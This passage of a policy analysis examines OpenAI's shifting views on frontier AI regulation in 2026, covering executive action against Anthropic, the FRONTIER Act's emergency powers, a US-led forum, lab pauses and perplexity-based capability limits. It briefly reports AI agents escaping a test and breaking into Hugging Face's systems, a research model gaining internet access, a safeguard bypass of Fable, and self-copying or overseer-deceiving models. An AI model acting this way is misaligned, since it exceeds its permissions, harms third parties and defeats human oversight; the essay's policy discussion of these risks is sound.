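Mowshowitz expected that if an evaluation came back "flashing red", national security officials would act whether or not Congress had authorised them, and the leading companies would comply without having to be ordered. Within two weeks the administration did something very similar.

On 2 June, the day OpenAI published its blueprint, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI. Companies could let the government examine a new model for up to 30 days before they shared it with trusted partners, a period officials had cut from 90 days, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. The order ruled out mandatory licences. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reported that Altman said the order "gets the balance right", although OpenAI wanted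 CAISI to lead the testing and the White House had chosen the National Security Agency.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against OpenAI's rival Anthropic. It ordered the company to get approval before foreign nationals used its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026). The public lost access to both. The department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. According to the law firm Steptoe, Anthropic promised in exchange to look for weaknesses in its own security, plan later releases with officials and disclose any malicious use.

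On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said the government had requested it. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, reported that OpenAI said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

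So a government can act within days without a new statute, at least when an American company runs the model on its own computers and can switch it off. But the order against Anthropic came after launch, which would be too late for a model that can copy itself, because an export order cannot recall the copies.

The government also acted so quickly that it left the rules very unclear. Officials and Anthropic disagreed about the basic facts. The government said someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could turn the model into a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. According to Lawfare, Anthropic said the method exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Without a published standard, outsiders could not judge whether the government was treating Anthropic and OpenAI alike.

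The legal basis was weak as well. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog called export-control law a poor fit. A Biden-era rule would have created a control category for model weights, but Trump's own Commerce Department had rescinded it in May 2025.

In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework the executive order called for, but did not publish it. Two months later, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare analysis, that it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who could see it and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

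In a piece for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, Adam Conner argued that secret, discretionary control would let a president reward friends and punish enemies. He pointed out that the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate matter. He wanted Congress to create a temporary blocking power, with mandatory disclosure and review by judges.

Anthropic also proposed letting the government block or reverse a release, as part of a testing regime modelled on aviation, two days before the Commerce Department acted against the company. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* noted this proposal, but called the administration's system "arbitrary" and the worst version of a licensing regime.

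These events weaken OpenAI's case for an evaluator that can only advise. Without a CAISI veto, the government could still block models, but officials would do so using laws written for other purposes, with no agreed test and no clear route of appeal. OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 gives it a selfish reason to prefer a defined power to block models.

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. Developers could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. According to Rep. Trahan's office, no federal official could restrict a model on these grounds in any other way.

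An outside verifier who judged the self-copying model's risk imminent would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The model's ability to escape might not be enough by itself for the Secretary to act, because the Secretary would need to find a present or impending risk that the model would materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. That threshold is high, but the Secretary's power would apply before a model's release, while CAISI's would not.

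### How far OpenAI moved after June

In July, two of OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 29 July, Altman said on Capitol Hill that he supported legislation to slow AI development, Semafor reported in *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026). Semafor did not name a bill or say how the law would slow development.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had once opposed the law. OpenAI wanted developers to promptly notify the victims whenever a model in development or testing broke through another organisation's security and reached protected systems or data. This would partly fill the gap in the blueprint's incident rule, though the notice would go to the victims rather than to a regulator.

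On 9 September came a fuller statement from Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He called for mandatory national regulation based on capabilities, and said Congress should act before it adjourned. He also endorsed four California bills that were on their way to Newsom:

- SB 813, a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks
- AB 1405, standards for AI auditors
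- SB 1119, protections for children who use companion chatbots
- AB 1864, screening by companies that make synthetic DNA or the equipment for it

Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills in the past, and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. His own view had shifted within two months. In July he had warned states against "mission creep" and said highly technical reviews were better left to federal experts. In September he still preferred federal rules for independent assessments, but wanted California to go first if Congress did not act. He was less candid about SB 53. He listed it among the laws OpenAI had supported, but in August 2025 he had asked Newsom to let companies satisfy state requirements through other agreements.

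Lehane wanted governments to agree on "shared safety bars" for when development should slow or stop, and promised that OpenAI would stop work it could not make safe. He did not say who would decide when a company had missed such a bar, or that a government should be able to block a model. On 14 September Altman welcomed a federal framework with "consistent safety requirements", according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*, but that phrase does not settle who would decide either.

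The next day Lehane backed parts of the FRONTIER Act. This was the first time OpenAI had supported a federal requirement for third parties to assess developers' work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. CBS News linked his support to the audits, not to the emergency power in section 8. OpenAI now supported much more scrutiny than it had in 2025, but none of the proposals it had published by then gave any official the power to stop a release.

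Congress has passed none of these proposals. Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and the House sent it to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Trump still opposed regulation that month, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). In late November there was still no federal law on frontier AI, and committees were competing to lead on one (Faisal, *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, 2026, drawing on New York Times reporting).

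## Do OpenAI's leaders think governments can act before superintelligence arrives?

In November 2025, OpenAI's leaders said that ordinary regulation could not do much if superintelligence arrived very fast. That is the closest they have come to saying that governments will be too late. In 2026 they asked for national laws and an international forum, but also argued that the leading laboratories should start limiting themselves before either existed.

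### What OpenAI wrote about "typical regulation"

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations*, an unsigned post of 6 November 2025, describes two schools of thought. In one, AI is a "normal technology" like the printing press or the internet, society has time to adapt, and the usual tools of public policy should work. OpenAI applied this view to AI at roughly its 2025 level, for which it wanted little extra regulation and no patchwork of 50 sets of state rules.

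On the other view, superintelligence develops and spreads faster than anything people have dealt with before. In that case, OpenAI wrote, we should "not expect typical regulation to be able to do much". It proposed working closely with the executive branches of several countries and with agencies such as their AI safety institutes, particularly on bioterrorism and self-improving AI. It also wanted frontier laboratories to agree on shared safety principles, and asked whether the whole field should slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement. The main aim was still accountability to public institutions, though "how we get there might have to differ from the past".

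OpenAI did not explain why speed would make regulation ineffective, but falling costs may be one reason. The company estimated that the cost of a given level of intelligence had been falling about 40-fold a year. If that continued and a law took three years to pass, the same ability would cost 64,000 times less by the time the law took effect, and any fixed spending threshold in it would be useless.

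That is a problem for rules with fixed numbers. Legislators can instead give an agency standing powers and let it change the thresholds, much as the licensing scheme Altman proposed in 2023 would have allowed. In that case, speed is a reason to legislate early. Executive agencies also can't easily act without legislation, since most of their powers come from it. When the US Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in June 2026, it moved within days but had to stretch a law written for exports.

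### From an inspectorate to a US-led forum

Altman returned to the nuclear comparison at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, proposing an international body similar to the IAEA, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). In the same speech, he said the world "urgently" needed to regulate AI and that centralising it in one company or country "could lead to ruin", as Daily Sabah's *AI regulation 'urgently' needed, OpenAI's Altman says* (2026) reported. Nine months earlier, he had told the Senate he was unsure the US needed a government body to set AI standards.

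By the G7 summit in June his message had changed, and he urged governments not to leave AI governance to the labs, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Governments Must Lead on AI Governance* (2026). Lehane told reporters afterwards that leaders and companies were uniting around a forum for democratic countries. He hoped its standards would help ensure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models", Semafor reported.

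In the Financial Times on 1 July, Altman called for a "US-led international forum" that would establish accepted standards, provide impartial analysis of AI's capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that followed the rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

The forum would work more like a club than an inspection agency. Members would follow the rules because they want access to American models, and the IAEA has no comparable reward to withhold. The offer came just one day after the Commerce Department lifted its order restricting foreigners' use of Anthropic's models. But the threat of losing access works best on countries that depend on American AI, and much less well on China, whose developers build their own strong models. It would not restrain the United States,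 which would lead the forum and is home to most of the leading laboratories.

OpenAI narrowed the request further on 21 September in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which asked for a mechanism to make national and international standards fit together, and for common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents. OpenAI wanted the United States to lead and the standards to cover recursive self-improvement, as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts* (2026) reported. OpenAI was thus asking governments for standards on a process it was itself trying to bring about, since the first goal listed in OpenAI's paper included building an automated AI researcher while finding ways for people to stay "part of the self-improvement loop".

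The next day, without naming whom he was answering, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

On 23 September Altman spoke to the UN Security Council at its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. He said the two main dangers were that AI would take control of the future away from people and that it would give a small group too much power. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he asked for rapid incident reporting and for common standards that would let countries compare evidence and verify compliance. He said the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

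He also said that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%, and that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it would stay under human control. Read literally, the first statement would rule out frontier training, because nobody can show that the risk is zero. The second is a workable rule, but somebody has to judge whether the case is strong enough, and Altman's proposals gave no international body that power.

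The plan depended on American leadership, but President Trump had just ruled out global regulation. OpenAI could argue that he was not rejecting a US-led forum for technical standards. That may be true, but making the forum more acceptable to him would also make it less like the IAEA.

Altman was blunter in private, if an October report in The Information is right. Citing unnamed sources, it described a staff meeting at which he laid out three possible outcomes: an IAEA-like body, a merger of laboratories, or one dominant company. He reportedly preferred the international body and called a single dominant company "terrible", but said OpenAI must not fall behind. The account is second-hand, so the wording may not be exact.

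The preference fits what he had said in public since 2023. The remark about falling behind is harder to reconcile with his UN speech, in which he denied that OpenAI was in a race that would force it into rash decisions. He could hold both views, since a laboratory that loses its lead also loses its influence over the others. But every leading laboratory can reason this way, and if they all do, none will slow down until an outside body makes them.

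### Why the laboratories might have to go first

In an April 2026 statement of its principles, OpenAI wrote that it expected periods when it would have to work with governments, international agencies and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. By September its leaders thought such a period was close. On 6 September Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, published an essay that called for stronger safeguards and international coordination and included a section on pacing recursive self-improvement. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalled a night in 2023 when early results on reasoning models convinced him that he would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in his lifetime.

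At about the same time, OpenAI released figures on how much AI was already speeding up its own research. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run AI agents, and researchers at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. These figures measure activity rather than progress, but they help explain the urgency. If AI is shortening the time between models, rules that take years to write will fall further behind with each new model.

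The case for acting before legislation is that laboratories control their own training runs and can change them in an afternoon. Altman backed Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's September call to "pace the frontier". On 29 September, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord was voluntary, although the White House was considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

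The laboratories also planned an industry standards body. It could start work sooner than a treaty organisation, but the companies it restrained would also write its rules. Even a private agreement could need the government's help, because American competition law restricts agreements among rivals to hold back their products.

OpenAI's best evidence that a company will restrain itself is a pause it had already begun when Altman spoke at the UN. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. No law required the pause, and rivals were free to carry on. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it now runs frontier training without live internet access and that a central system can now cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

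The pause is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do about superintelligence. It lasted eleven days and came only after a failure, and OpenAI alone decided when the problem was fixed. The pause was also a response to poor containment, so it does not show whether the company would hold back a well-contained model because it was too capable. ABC News noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both still released new models in the week after they called for a slower pace.

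A single company's pause may also have little effect on the field. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. OpenAI said its own pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and argued that cautious laboratories need shared rules so that they are not left behind.

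### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

OpenAI proposed such rules on the same day as Anthropic's announcement. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, described a push to cap models' intelligence that was already emerging at The Curve, a conference of AI executives, officials and non-profit leaders in early October.

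Their reason went beyond the usual worry about AI with the wrong goals. They wrote that even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. In 2023 the founders had suggested limiting how fast AI capability grows each year. The new proposal would limit the level it reaches, so a developer would have to stay at its current level until it could show adequate safeguards, however long that took.

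They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its perplexity is the *n*th root of 1/*p*, where *p* is the product of the probabilities it gave to the *n* tokens that actually came next.

Suppose a model gave the four tokens in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. These multiply to 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the model's score is 4. On average, it was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would score 2. Because lower scores are better, a limit on capability would be a minimum score that developers agreed not to go below until they had shown their safeguards.

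Pachocki (2026) had argued for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November and published OpenAI's own scores, even though they showed competitors more clearly where the company stood. He argued that most of what modern AI can do comes from training a very good predictor of text, and that later methods mainly put that intelligence to use.

A perplexity threshold would not have to change each time training methods became more efficient, unlike the computing-power threshold that Altman suggested in 2023. Developers can also measure perplexity during training, well before release. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR calling perplexity a natural metric for limits.

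Mowshowitz welcomed the publication but pointed out that perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and so misses "at least half the picture". GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but scored about the same in OpenAI's own results, because most of the company's progress in between came from training after pretraining and from reasoning models. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed all of that progress.

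He also noted that scores are hard to compare between laboratories. One reason is that laboratories split text into tokens differently. If another model gave the same passage the same overall probability of 1/256 but split it into eight tokens, its perplexity would be 2 instead of 4, even though it predicted the text no better. Scoring by character would fix this, but differences in training data would remain.

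A harder problem is that Altman and Brockman want a limit relative to human ability, and no perplexity score is defined as human level. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. Regulators could know a model's perplexity and still not know whether it could deceive its overseers. Altman and Brockman partly recognised this, since they wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That would test control better than perplexity does, but regulators would need a separate way to measure it.

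They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories obeyed it, or what would happen to one that did not, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They left society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but did not say how it would decide. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the post, Downes (2026) called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

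That criticism is too harsh on the principle, because a duty to prove safeguards before each step could stop a developer for years. But it is fair to the proposal as it stands, since a laboratory could sign up today, set its own first limit above anything it planned to build, and change nothing. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, made the more obvious complaint that Altman runs one of the companies setting the pace.

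### How much time is there, and how long do laws take?

In 2023 OpenAI's founders thought it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most domains by 2033. OpenAI's leaders have since forecast major advances sooner. Altman said in New Delhi that by 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* that Pachocki warned AI-driven research could bring rapid breakthroughs in model training as early as 2027.

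Outside forecasters expect something similar. In its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The update put the chance of AI beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Nextgov/FCW reported that month that Sentinel, another forecasting group, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

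Governments' past speed gives a rough idea of what they could finish by then.

| Precedent | Time taken | Finish if a similar process began in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US export order on Anthropic's models | Days | December 2026 |
| California, from the introduction of SB 1047 to SB 53 taking effect | 23 months | November 2028 |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 3 years 3 months | March 2030 |
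| IAEA, from Eisenhower's speech to its opening | 3 years 7 months | July 2030 |
| Nuclear inspection treaty, from the same speech to entry into force | 16 years 3 months | March 2043 |

A federal law could come sooner than the table suggests, because the FRONTIER Act is already drafted. But if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, the bill lapses and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Even if the next Congress passed it in March, the 180 days allowed for writing the detailed rules would run until September.

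The leading powers can also agree on a treaty quickly when they want one. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union finished negotiating a partial ban on nuclear tests in less than two weeks in July 1963, and it took effect that October. But they had been discussing a ban since the 1950s, and no comparable negotiation on superintelligence is under way.

Short forecasts and slow treaties do not by themselves prove that governments will be too late. That conclusion needs four further premises:

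1. The event that matters is close. For control, this may be the start of recursive self-improvement, which would come before superintelligence itself.
2. Governments need new laws or treaties, because the powers they already have are not enough.
3. Neither companies nor governments will slow development and so push the date back.
4. Rules that arrive after the event will no longer work.

OpenAI's leaders seem to accept the first premise, but their own proposals depend on the third being false. If laboratories can agree to stop at a threshold until they have proved that their safeguards work, the date superintelligence arrives depends partly on their decisions, and governments could use the extra time to legislate.

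A law passed in 2027 would be in time only if it covered every developer able to build superintelligence, including those in China, and if officials could recognise a dangerous model and had the power to stop it. OpenAI's blueprint would not give CAISI that power, and nobody yet has a reliable measure of progress towards recursive self-improvement. If Pachocki's earliest date is right, the executive agencies that OpenAI wanted to rely on in November 2025 may have to act with little more than their current powers.
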